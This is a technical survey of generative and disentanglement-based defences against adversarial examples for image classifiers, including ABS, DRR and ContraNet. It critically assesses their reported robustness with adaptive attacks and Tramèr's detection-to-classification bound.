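An ordinary classifier learns $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the image. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) instead learned $p(x|y)$, the probability of the image given the label, and applied Bayes' rule, $p(y|x) \propto p(x|y)\,p(y)$. They did this partly because ordinary networks often give confident labels to images that look like noise, since training does not control their output far from the training data.

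Their model, called ABS for "analysis by synthesis", has ten VAEs, each trained on the images of a single digit. It classifies an image $x$ in three steps:

1. For each class $c$, it decodes 8,000 random codes and keeps the best one.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It compares the resulting scores and outputs the class with the highest.

Up to a constant, the score is

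$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z) - x\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 \right],$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the image that the decoder for class $c$ produces from code $z$, and $\sigma$ is the assumed pixel noise. The first term rewards a close match. The second penalises codes that are unusual for the class, so a generator gets less credit for matching the image with a freakish digit.

An attacker can fool a VAE's encoder, so ABS uses its encoders only in training. To classify an image, it instead runs a search that takes a lot of computation. With ten classes, the model decodes 80,000 images to label one input, before any gradient descent.

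The code $z$ acts as the semantic factor because each VAE is trained on only one class, so its code captures only what varies among images of that digit, such as slant and pen width. Training also pulls the codes of every class towards the same standard normal distribution, so $z$ alone should reveal little about the label. However, the codes of different VAEs need not correspond. An entry that controls slant for 7s may control width for 4s, so ABS can't transfer handwriting style from one digit to another, though classification doesn't require this.

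Something like leakage can still occur if a generator is too flexible. If the generator for 7s could also produce a good 1, then an image of a 1 would match both classes, and only the penalty on unusual codes would separate the two classes' scores.

### Why a small perturbation changes the scores only a little

Let $e$ be the L2 distance from the image to the best match from the correct generator, and $d$ the distance to the nearest image that any wrong generator can produce. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can increase the first distance to at most $e + \varepsilon$ and reduce the second to no less than $d - \varepsilon$. Leaving aside the penalty on codes, the label cannot change as long as $e + \varepsilon < d - \varepsilon$, or

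$$\varepsilon < \frac{d - e}{2}.$$

If $e = 3$ and $d = 5$, no perturbation with an L2 size below 1 can succeed. An ordinary network has no comparable built-in limit, since its layers can amplify a small change into a large one.

Schott and colleagues derived a version of this bound that includes the penalty. On the MNIST test images, it guaranteed the label against perturbations of up to 0.69 on average, compared with 0.48 for an earlier defence with a guarantee. But the calculation assumes the search finds the nearest image from every wrong class. If it misses one, the true $d$ is smaller than the computed one and the guaranteed perturbation size is too large. Schott and colleagues argue that the search is reliable because the codes have few entries and the decoders are smooth. This is plausible but unproven, so 0.69 is an estimate.

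### Results on MNIST by norm

The evaluation covered L2, L∞ and L0, which counts the changed pixels. The table gives accuracy when the attacker uses the most effective of many attacks on each image, with the median size of the smallest successful perturbation in brackets.

| Model | Clean images | L2, budget 1.5 | L∞, budget 0.3 | L0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) | 19% (9) |
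| Ordinary network, binarised input | 98.5% | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) | 38% (11) |
| Adversarial training for L∞ | 98.8% | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) | 78% (22) |
| ABS, binarised input | 99.0% | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) | 82% (36) |

Adversarial training for L∞ gave the best accuracy at the L∞ budget but was worse than no defence under L0. ABS was much better under L2 and L0 but kept only 8% accuracy under L∞. The bound may explain this low accuracy, because changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an L2 distance of 8.4, far more than the L2 budget of 1.5.

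Binarising the input, which rounds each pixel to black or white, raised the L∞ accuracy of ABS to 77%. It also raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so much of the gain probably does not come from the generators. Rounding cut the L2 accuracy of ABS from 80% to 39%. Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness in all three norms, but no single version of their model achieves it in all three. Rounding is also of little use on photographs, because many of their pixels are neither black nor white.

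The appearance of the successful attacks is a better sign. The smallest perturbations that fooled an ordinary network were almost invisible, while those that fooled ABS often produced an image between the original digit and the predicted one, which a person might also find hard to classify.

The search inside ABS makes exact gradients hard to compute, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give the model an unfair advantage. To address this, they estimated gradients numerically, ran attacks that need only the predicted label, and designed an attack for ABS itself, which finds the best match from a wrong class's generator and moves the image towards it step by step. This custom attack was evidently one of the weakest against the binarised model, leaving 97% accuracy at the L2 budget, whereas DeepFool with estimated gradients left 41%.

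### One autoencoder with a region for each class

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, used a single encoder $f$ and decoder $g$ and gave each class its own region of the code space. Each class $y$ has a fixed centre $\mu_y$, and training minimises

$$\|x - g(f(x) + \eta)\|^2 + \alpha \|f(x) - \mu_y\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise of fixed size and $\alpha$ sets how strongly codes cluster around their centres. The nearest centre determines the label, and the offset from it holds the semantics. On MNIST, the centres were about 1.41 apart and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the classes hardly overlapped.

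The model rejects an input if its code is too far from the nearest centre or if the decoded image differs too much from the input. An attacker who moves the code of a 7 into the middle of the region for 1s passes the first check but should fail the second. To succeed, the attacker must pass both checks with one small perturbation.

The checks rejected few clean images. On MNIST, the model labelled 97.97% correctly, mislabelled 0.22% and rejected 1.81%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it labelled 92.80% correctly, mislabelled 4.58% and rejected 2.62%. When Ghosh and colleagues let the noise level vary instead of fixing it, reconstructions became blurrier, the error threshold had to rise, and the model rejected far fewer attacked images.

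When the model rejects an image, it can search for the code whose decoded image is closest to the input and use that code's label. This is analysis by synthesis with one shared decoder. The search recovered the correct label for 97% of MNIST images attacked with FGSM at a perturbation budget of 0.06, and for 87% at 0.30.

Most of the attacks in the paper targeted only the encoder. FGSM caused at most 3.89% of MNIST images to be misclassified, and the model rejected every image produced by PGD with default settings. These are grey-box results because the attacks did not account for the decoder, which would expose them.

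Ghosh and colleagues also built an adaptive attack designed to reduce the reconstruction error, the distance to a wrong class's centre and the size of the perturbation all at once. They ran it on 1,000 images from each of MNIST and SVHN, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image, and none of the 9,000 attempts per dataset succeeded.

That record is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The attack penalised large perturbations but set no hard limit on their size, so it could have replaced a 2 with a genuine 6. It found no such solution, so either the penalty was too high or the optimisation got stuck. When the attack started from random noise without the penalty, a few results passed both checks, and they looked like genuine digits. Accuracy at increasing perturbation budgets would have been more informative.

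### How the deep Bayes classifier failed

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) proposed "deep Bayes" classifiers, which model the image $x$, the label $y$ and a latent code $z$ together. There are several ways to factor such a joint distribution. One is

$$p(x, y, z) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(x|y, z),$$

in which the label and the code are independent causes of the image, so $z$ is a semantic factor. The version that did best in the original tests, called GBZ, was

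$$p(x, y, z) = p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(x|z).$$

Here the image and the label both come from $z$, so $z$ has to contain the class along with everything else.

To score a class, GBZ draws ten codes from an encoder that receives the image and the candidate label. One decoder reconstructs the image from each code, and another predicts the label. The score combines the reconstruction error, the error of the predicted label, and two terms for how probable the code is. On CIFAR-10, the model uses features from VGG, an ordinary pre-trained classifier, instead of pixels. A detector then rejects inputs whose class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class.

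The paper reported that deep Bayes classifiers were more robust than ordinary ones and that its detection methods worked against many recent attacks. Even attacks with L∞ budgets of 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10 did not reduce accuracy to zero.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took this last result as evidence that the attacks were too weak. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every pixel of any image the same grey, which would leave any defence with nothing to classify.

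They re-tested GBZ at much smaller perturbation budgets, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Running PGD for longer did not help, but trying a few thousand random perturbations per image reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. This happened because the classifier's scores vary randomly. Given the same unaltered test image repeatedly, it chose a wrong label 5–10% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, submitting one image 50 times gives a 92% chance of at least one wrong label.

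Tramèr and colleagues then compared the four terms of the score and found that only the error of the predicted label differed much between classes, so the generative terms had almost no influence on the decision. They ran PGD against the label term alone, using 100 codes per step to average out the randomness, and reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets. The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

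On CIFAR-10, a simple attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. It altered an image until its VGG features matched those of a real image from another class, so every later step, including the detector, received what looked like a normal input. On MNIST, the adversarial examples worked about 90% of the time, and every time when the random draws were fixed.

The original evaluation applied general-purpose attacks to a complicated score without identifying which part of the score decided the label. On CIFAR-10, the defence also took its features from an undefended network, so a better generative model of those features would not have helped.

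ABS has no label decoder and no VGG features, and its scores depend on distances in pixel space. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on it. GBZ's failure therefore doesn't refute ABS's results on MNIST, though it does show that being generative isn't enough to make a classifier robust.

### Why the approach did not carry over to photographs

In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS labelled only 54% of clean images correctly, while ordinary networks reach about 95%. The search also needs more computation with each added class. With 1,000 classes, it would decode 8 million images for each input.

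*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) likewise found its generative classifier robust on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. To study the difference, it placed MNIST digits on CIFAR backgrounds. The digits are still as easy to tell apart, but the generator now has to model complex backgrounds unrelated to the label.

Scenery can weaken the guarantee that ABS gives. In the earlier example, the distances were 3 to the correct class and 5 to the nearest wrong one. If both generators also miss the background by a distance of 12, the distances become $\sqrt{3^2 + 12^2} \approx 12.4$ and $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = 13$, because squared errors add. The guaranteed perturbation size falls from 1 to about 0.32, although the digit is just as clear. This is the worst case, in which the two generators make opposite errors in the background. If they made identical errors, the attacker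 would gain nothing from them, but separately trained generators have no reason to do so. Random differences in how well they draw grass or sky can also outweigh the evidence about the object, which would lower accuracy on clean images.

A better generator would reduce these errors, but *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* proves that even a near-perfect conditional generative model is not guaranteed to reject adversarial examples with high probability.

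A simple example makes this plausible. A model of cat images could generate correct cats 99% of the time and slightly altered dogs the other 1%. Its average log-likelihood on real cats would be at most $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ lower than a perfect model's, a difference that would barely affect training. Yet the log-likelihood of an altered dog would be only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ lower than under a model that generates only altered dogs, which is small compared with the usual differences in log-likelihood between photographs. If the dog model assigns these altered dogs a low likelihood, the classifier will label them cats, and a threshold on likelihood will not reject them. The same argument applies to stronger generators, including the diffusion models that some later defences use as classifiers.

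### What adaptive testing requires

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including GBZ, and circumvented all of them. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but those attacks were inadequate. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong quantity. One of the thirteen defences labels an image by the nearest class centre in a feature space, much as the model of Ghosh and colleagues does. Rescaling its class scores before a standard attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Moving the features directly towards a wrong centre reduced it to below 0.5%.

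Detectors can fail in a similar way. One that measures how class scores respond to random noise had a claimed detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of a real image from another class, and the detector caught none of them. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are either unusually close to a class boundary or unusually confident, so a detector may learn to recognise these traits rather than adversarial examples in general.

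None of this required new techniques, but every defence required its own analysis, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can therefore expose a weak defence, but surviving it doesn't prove that a defence is strong. Tramèr and colleagues also caution that the idea behind a broken defence may still work in some other version, though its designers would have to show this with a strong adaptive evaluation.

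### Two robustness claims from 2025 that rest on FGSM

FGSM is a single-step attack and among the weakest gradient attacks, and the MNIST results for ABS show how much it can overstate robustness. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, ABS kept 34% accuracy under FGSM, 13% under its iterative version, and 8% under all L∞ attacks combined. Two papers from 2025 nevertheless use FGSM as their only adversarial attack to argue that disentanglement improves robustness.

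*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) presents Aux-VAE, which ties some entries of its code to known physical factors and leaves the rest free. For simulated images of galaxies, these factors include radius and brightness. When the researchers attacked 1,000 test images, the reconstructions from Aux-VAE and another model trained with known factors were more similar to the inputs than those from a $\beta$-VAE, a VAE with $\beta$ above 1.

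The experiment used no classifier, so it did not measure robust accuracy. The $\beta$-VAE also used $\beta = 10$ while Aux-VAE used $\beta = 5$, so the difference in results may come from blurrier reconstructions rather than disentanglement.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, did measure classification. Their method uses independent component analysis (ICA) to separate the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. ICA looks for a linear re-coding whose entries are statistically independent. It can work without labels because it assumes that the factors are mixed linearly and that at most one is normally distributed. This rules out the rotation of normal factors that stops unsupervised methods in general from identifying the factors. The method does not designate entries as class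 or semantics, and a classifier learns which ones matter from up to 16 labelled images per class.

Averaged over 11 datasets with 16 images per class, the fine-tuned ICA method was 77.6% accurate on clean images and 35.5% accurate under FGSM with a budget of 0.05. Tip-Adapter-F, a similar method without ICA, reached 33.2% under the same attack. The ICA method's 2.3-point lead may just reflect a better classifier, since it led by about as much (2.4 points) under random noise, the only other perturbation in the main experiments. A better classifier is less likely to explain the results without fine-tuning, where the ICA method was slightly less accurate than the similar method on clean images but led by 31.8% to 25.5% under FGSM.

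Even so, the two methods differ in more than ICA, since the new one also mixes image and text features. Jiang and colleagues tested removing only ICA, but they measured the effect only on clean images, where performance fell by 1.7 points. Repeating that comparison under PGD would test their claim much better and should be easy, because ICA amounts to multiplying the features by a fixed matrix, and gradients pass through it.

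## Detecting attacks by pairing class features with semantic features

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and only assesses whether its label can be trusted. This can take much less computation than ABS, which has to search ten generators for the best match. The victim model has already predicted a class, so the detector can use a single decoder to rebuild the image from that class, then compare the result with the input. Zhang and colleagues built such a detector, DRR (Disentangled Representation-based Reconstruction), in 2021 and revised it heavily in 2022.

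### How DRR rebuilds an image

DRR takes the class factor from the victim model itself, using its logits $C(x)$. A separately trained encoder $E$ supplies the semantic factor, and a decoder $g$ combines them:

$$x' = g(C(x), E(x)).$$

The detector flags the image if the reconstruction error $\|x' - x\|_2$ exceeds a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues use logits because they hold more information than a bare label, which helps the decoder. Their other reason is that an adversarial example's logits must differ from the original image's, however the attacker builds it, or the label would not change.

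Logits carry some information about handwriting, though, so $C(x)$ is not a pure class factor. For example, a 7 that looks a little like a 1 gets a higher score for "1" than other 7s do. This extra information helps to reconstruct clean images, but because logits vary continuously, an attacker can choose from more than ten class codes.

Attacks that barely succeed cause another problem. The victim model might give a clean image a top probability of 0.9 and an attacked one only 0.2. With such flat logits, the decoder hardly knows which class to draw. The 2021 version therefore sharpened any logits whose standard deviation was below a limit $\sigma$ taken from the training images:

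$$c \leftarrow \alpha c - (\alpha - 1)\,\mathrm{mean}(c), \qquad \alpha = 3.$$

This triples each logit's distance from the mean. The 2022 version instead uses softened logits, in which the winning class dominates less.

### Training on mismatched pairs

To keep the decoder from relying only on $E(x)$ and ignoring the logits, DRR also trains on *counterexamples*, which combine an image's semantic factor with the wrong class factor. These imitate the mismatch an attack creates between the two factors, so DRR needs no adversarial examples in training.

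The 2021 version takes the wrong class factor from another image $x_j$ and decodes $x'_{i,j} = g(C(x_j), E(x_i))$. The 2022 version moves the largest logit of $x_i$ to the position of a different class, for example from "7" to "1". This is probably closer to a real attack, which raises the score of a wrong class without copying the logits of any particular image.

The 2021 paper gives the training terms in full. With $\hat{x}_i$ for the image plus random noise, the reconstruction loss is

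$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{MSE}\left(x_i,\; g(C(\hat{x}_i), E(\hat{x}_i))\right)\right],$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The decoder has to return the clean image from the noisy one, which keeps harmless noise from raising the error. Another term, $L_2$, requires the victim model to give the rebuilt image the same logits as the input.

Counterexamples have no correct image to aim at. Zhang and colleagues wanted them to differ from the normal reconstruction $x'_i$ without ending up far away, since wildly unrealistic images would not teach the decoder much. They used a *hinge loss*, which is positive only until a margin is reached:

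$$L_3 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \neq i} \max\left(0,\; d - \|x'_{i,j} - x'_i\|_2\right)\right].$$

The term pushes the two images apart until their distance is $d$ and has no effect beyond that distance. The 2022 version has two hinge losses.

The margin in the 2021 version, 0.35 on CIFAR-10, looks too small. If it is an ordinary L2 distance, changing each of the 3,072 values by about 0.006 is enough to satisfy it, which is less than the L∞ budget of 0.01 in the paper's main PGD test. The paper plots reconstruction errors on a scale from 5 to 25. Unless the code averages the distance over pixels, the margin term would nearly always be zero, and training would depend almost entirely on the rest of the loss.

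Much of that would depend on $L_4$, which adds noise to the counterexample and requires the victim model's logits for it to match those for $x_j$. This forces the decoder to use the class factor, but tiny perturbations can fool the victim model. The decoder could therefore in principle satisfy $L_4$ by producing an adversarial example of its own, an image that still looks like $x_i$ but gets the label of $x_j$. The added noise makes this harder. A discriminator also pushes all decoded images to look real, but it is not given the intended label, so it cannot penalize a convincing 7 when the decoder was supposed to draw a 1.

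### Mismatched training matters more than the split

The 2022 version included an ablation on CIFAR-10 using PGD attacks with an L∞ budget. The AUC was 0.769 with both factors but no mismatched pairs, and 0.942 with the full loss. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training the decoder on mismatched pairs of class and semantics, and only a small part comes from supplying the two through separate inputs.

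Mismatched training matters because class information can leak into the semantic code. No term in the loss removes that information, and the only limit on the code is its length, which is 4 entries on MNIST and 128 on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 version. A decoder trained only on matching pairs can therefore learn to reconstruct images with little use of the logits. Training on mismatched pairs makes its output depend on them.

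Jha and colleagues described this situation for image generation, where the decoder learns to ignore class information that remains in the semantic code. This matters less for a detector, because the reconstruction error depends only on the decoder's output. But the decoder learned to ignore that information from counterexamples made from clean images, so an attacker who can alter both inputs might find a combination for which the decoder uses the leaked class information.

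### Results of the 2021 version

Zhang and colleagues compared DRR with two families of autoencoder detectors. One decodes the output of a trained encoder, as MagNet does, and the other decodes only the victim model's logits. Each family has two variants, one trained to reduce only pixel errors and one trained to reduce errors in the rebuilt image's logits as well. To make the comparison fair, they gave all the detectors the same network sizes and a discriminator. The table gives the range of AUCs over eight attacks on each dataset. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

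| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only, both variants | 0.07–0.76 | 0.50–0.73 | 0.44–0.66 |
| Logits only, pixel loss | 0.83–0.99 | 0.83–0.97 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Logits only, pixel and logit loss | 0.86–0.99 | 0.84–0.97 | 0.82–0.90 |
| DRR | 0.94–1.00 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.995–0.999 |

Most of the improvement over an ordinary autoencoder comes simply from using logits. On MNIST, the detectors that used only logits did slightly better than DRR against FGSM, CW and the weaker of two PGD attacks under L2. DRR's large advantage was on CIFAR-10.

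The encoder-only detector's AUC of 0.07 means that clean images almost always had larger reconstruction errors than attacked ones, the opposite of what the test assumes. Reversing the test would have given 0.93. But the same detector had an AUC of 0.76 against another attack on the same dataset, so a defender could not simply reverse the rule.

### Why the CIFAR-10 figures fell

The 2022 version tested MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Its AUCs on CIFAR-10 were between 0.84 and 0.94, far from the near-perfect results of the year before. Several things had changed:

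- The class factor went from raw to softened logits.
- Mismatched pairs came from moving the largest logit, where they had previously used the logits of another image.
- The loss had two hinge terms where it had previously had one.
- The attacks used different perturbation budgets. The first version had used L∞ budgets of 0.01 for PGD and 0.05 for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

With so many changes at once, the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. But the original figures were suspicious to begin with, because they are better than DRR's own mechanism should allow. The victim model mislabelled 13.1% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. The class factor of those images is wrong without any attack, so their reconstructions should be poor too. If the detector scored them like attacked images and ranked everything else perfectly, its AUC would be

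$$0.869 + 0.131 \times 0.5 \approx 0.93.$$

This limit isn't strict, because the victim model may have low confidence on the images it mislabels, and the correct class may then still have a high logit. Leaving those images out of the test would also remove the limit. Still, 0.999 is far above it.

The result for PGD with an L2 budget of 0.1 raises a similar doubt. The victim model still classified 74.4% of images correctly, so most predicted labels had not changed, yet DRR's AUC was 0.9988. Either the test included only successful attacks, or the detector was reacting to something other than a mismatch between class and semantics. The revised range of 0.84 to 0.94 is much more plausible.

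### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

The 2022 results include a true positive rate of 0.851 at a true negative rate of 0.9. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the detector flags about 85 attacks and 9,990 clean images out of every 100,000 inputs, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{85.1}{85.1 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.8\%.$$

Someone checking the alarms by hand would look at about 118 images for each attack found. For half of the alarms to be real at the same true positive rate, the detector would have to flag only about 0.085% of clean images instead of 10%. An AUC doesn't show whether the detector can do this, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

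The same detector would be more useful where attacks are common. If one input in ten were an attack, about 49% of alarms would be real. The detector could also trigger a check that takes little computation, such as a second classifier, so that a false alarm would only use some extra computation.

### The adaptive test

All of these figures come from grey-box attacks. For an adaptive attack, Zhang and colleagues combined the two aims in a weighted loss. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ within the budget that minimises

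$$\alpha L_{\mathrm{RE}}(x') - L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x', y),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{RE}}$ is DRR's reconstruction error, $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the victim model's cross-entropy for the true label, and $\alpha$ sets how much effort goes into hiding (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one used for sharpening).

In the 2021 version, $\alpha$ ranged from 100 to 100,000. The victim model was more accurate under these attacks than under ordinary PGD, and its accuracy rose with $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that DRR makes successful attacks harder, but any attack weighted mostly toward a second goal would be expected to lose some strength. The relevant measure is how many attacks both fool the classifier and pass the detector.

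The 2022 version does not settle this either. It ran about 20 steps and plotted the victim model's accuracy and the detector's AUC separately, but did not report a joint success rate. It showed curves for MNIST and SVHN and said only that the CIFAR results were similar.

Separate curves for the classifier and the detector don't show how often an attack fools both. Suppose an attack makes the classifier mislabel 40% of images, and the detector misses 40% of all attacked images. The attack succeeds 40% of the time if the missed images are exactly the mislabelled ones, and never if the missed images all kept their correct labels. An AUC is even less informative because it doesn't show how many attacks the detector misses at any particular threshold.

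Twenty steps is also very few for an attack that has to meet two goals through a classifier, an encoder and a decoder. More steps, random restarts and a choice of $\alpha$ for each image would all help the attacker. The test shows that one short attack had limited success, which only weakly supports the claim that DRR resists adaptive attackers.

### Detection implies classification at half the budget

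A claim that a detector is robust can also be tested without building an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for perturbations half as large. If that classifier would be far better than any known one, the claim about the detector deserves suspicion.

Treat the victim model and detector as one system that outputs either a label or a rejection. It is robust on an image $x$ with budget $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The new classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and works as follows:

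1. It runs the system on $\hat{x}$ and outputs the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, it searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and outputs the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image $x''$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

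$$\|x - x''\| \leq \|x - \hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x} - x''\| \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The system is robust within $\varepsilon$ and did not reject $x''$, so the label it gave $x''$ must be correct. The argument resembles a standard result that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

To apply this to published results, Tramèr adds up everything that can go wrong:

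$$\text{robust accuracy} \geq 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - R,$$

where FPR is the share of clean images flagged, FNR is the share of attacks missed and $R$ is the classifier's error on clean images. The bound is pessimistic because it counts an image twice if it has two of these problems.

Consider an L∞ budget of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, and suppose that DRR's rates of 0.851 and 0.9 held against every possible attack. With the 13.1% clean error of the victim model in the 2021 version, the bound is

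$$1 - 0.1 - 0.149 - 0.131 = 0.62.$$

This would imply a classifier with at least 62% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.075, or about 19/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 44% at 13/255, a budget about a third smaller. If the detector's rates held in the worst case, it would therefore be a major advance in robust classification, which Zhang and colleagues do not claim. Stronger attacks would probably reduce the rates.

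High accuracy at the same budget would not be suspicious on MNIST. In tests by Schott and colleagues, adversarial training kept 88% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, four times the halved budget.

### How much weight the reduction can bear

The theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. The search in step 2 is impractical for a neural network, so the implied classifier is theoretical. Perhaps slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, though Tramèr thinks this unlikely. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. ABS arguably tries to gain robustness by using more computation, but it has worked only on MNIST.

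Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, not including DRR. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. One detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another was claimed to withstand L2 perturbations of 8.9 on MNIST. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different class, so an attacker with that budget can usually replace the digit with a different one.

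Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already bypassed ten detectors, some with attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theory closely. A certified classifier kept 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and a certified detector kept 37% at 8/255. No attack within these budgets can lower those accuracies, so the option to reject inputs seems to let a model withstand about twice the budget at similar accuracy, but not much more than that.

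### ContraNet

ContraNet, a detector similar to DRR, faced much harder tests. *MixDefense* (2021) first used it as one layer of a larger system, to catch small perturbations. *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) then developed it into a complete detector.

The method uses only the predicted label as its class factor, without the other logits. An encoder, trained with a divergence term like that of a VAE, compresses the image into a semantic code. The generator receives the label in every layer, where it sets the mean and scale of the activations. This makes it harder for the generator to ignore the class. The semantic code also enters at several depths to preserve fine detail when the label is correct.

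Like DRR, ContraNet trains on mismatches. A discriminator receives the difference between the input and the rebuilt image, and learns to predict whether the label was correct. The generator then trains against the discriminator, so that correct labels give close reconstructions. ContraNet uses this discriminator only during training.

ContraNet replaces DRR's pixel distance with three tests, and rejects the input if any one of them fails:

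- A *deep metric model* extracts features from the input and from the rebuilt image and predicts whether the label was right. It does most of the work against small perturbations.
- SSIM, a standard formula for structural similarity, compares the two images directly. It starts to matter when perturbations are very large.
- Another discriminator looks only at the rebuilt image and judges its quality, since a wrong label tends to produce an unrealistic picture. An attacker finds it hard to influence because it never receives the input.

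Unlike DRR, ContraNet learns from attacks, because its metric model was also trained on PGD examples. This should help it against PGD and closely related methods.

In grey-box tests on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, ContraNet caught 92.6% of PGD attacks and 92.5% of CW attacks while flagging at most 5% of clean images. (Yang, Gao and colleagues call this setting "white-box" because the attacker knows everything about the classifier.) With the limit on flagged clean images lowered to 3%, ContraNet caught 83.6% of PGD attacks. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 1.8% of the images it flagged would be attacks at the 5% limit, and about 2.7% at the 3% limit.

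### ContraNet under adaptive attack

Yang, Gao and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier, the encoder, the generator and all three tests. They reported robust accuracy for the classifier and detector together, which is the share of attacks that fail because either the classifier gives the right label or the detector rejects the image. At a 5% false alarm rate, robust accuracy was 55.3% against an adaptive version of CW with 1,000 steps.

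Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to break detectors, was stronger. When an attack uses a weighted loss, progress against the classifier can undo progress against the detector. Orthogonal-PGD has two versions that address this problem. The first chooses at each step whether to attack the classifier or the detector. The second removes from each gradient the part that would interfere with the other goal. The table gives ContraNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the second version, with 1,000 steps.

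| Defence and attack target | L∞ budget 0.01 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ContraNet, attack on all parts | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| ContraNet, attack on the metric model only | 79.3% | 38.1% |
| ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier, attack on the metric model only | 93.7% | 89.8% |

ContraNet's 38.1% robust accuracy at the larger budget is an improvement over four earlier detectors, which had 0%, but it is far below the 90.6% that ContraNet kept under grey-box PGD with the same budget. Aiming the attack at only one of the three tests lowered ContraNet's robust accuracy by another 26 points. Outside researchers might find a better target, so 38.1% is best read as an upper limit.

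If the grey-box figure held in the worst case, Tramèr's bound would imply a classifier with about 81% robust accuracy at 4/255, once 5% is subtracted for false alarms and 4.5% for clean errors. That is slightly more than the 79% of the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison. The adaptive result does not imply an improvement on that classifier.

The 89.8% in the last row doesn't either. The adversarially trained classifier mislabelled 14.7% of clean images, which puts the bound at about 70%. That result is plausible, though much of it is due to adversarial training. Yang, Gao and colleagues found that ContraNet did better without the adversarially trained classifier at budgets above 0.1.

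They argue that successful attacks on ContraNet are "self-defeating". To pass the tests, the image has to resemble what the generator draws for the wrong class, and at some point it genuinely belongs to that class. Their pictures support this for large budgets, where attacked images come to look like the target. But the argument can hardly explain why 62% of attacks succeeded at a budget of 8/255, since changing each pixel by 3% rarely turns a car into a horse.

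ContraNet also has trouble with classes that look alike, such as the more than one hundred dog breeds in ImageNet, because changing the label barely changes the picture. Yang, Gao and colleagues consider this a minor risk, since confusing two breeds is seldom dangerous. ContraNet also needs about 17 times as much computation per image as the DenseNet classifier it protected on CIFAR-10. In grey-box tests on larger photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, it still caught between 92% and 97% of attacks, but all the adaptive tests used CIFAR-10.

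### Later detectors

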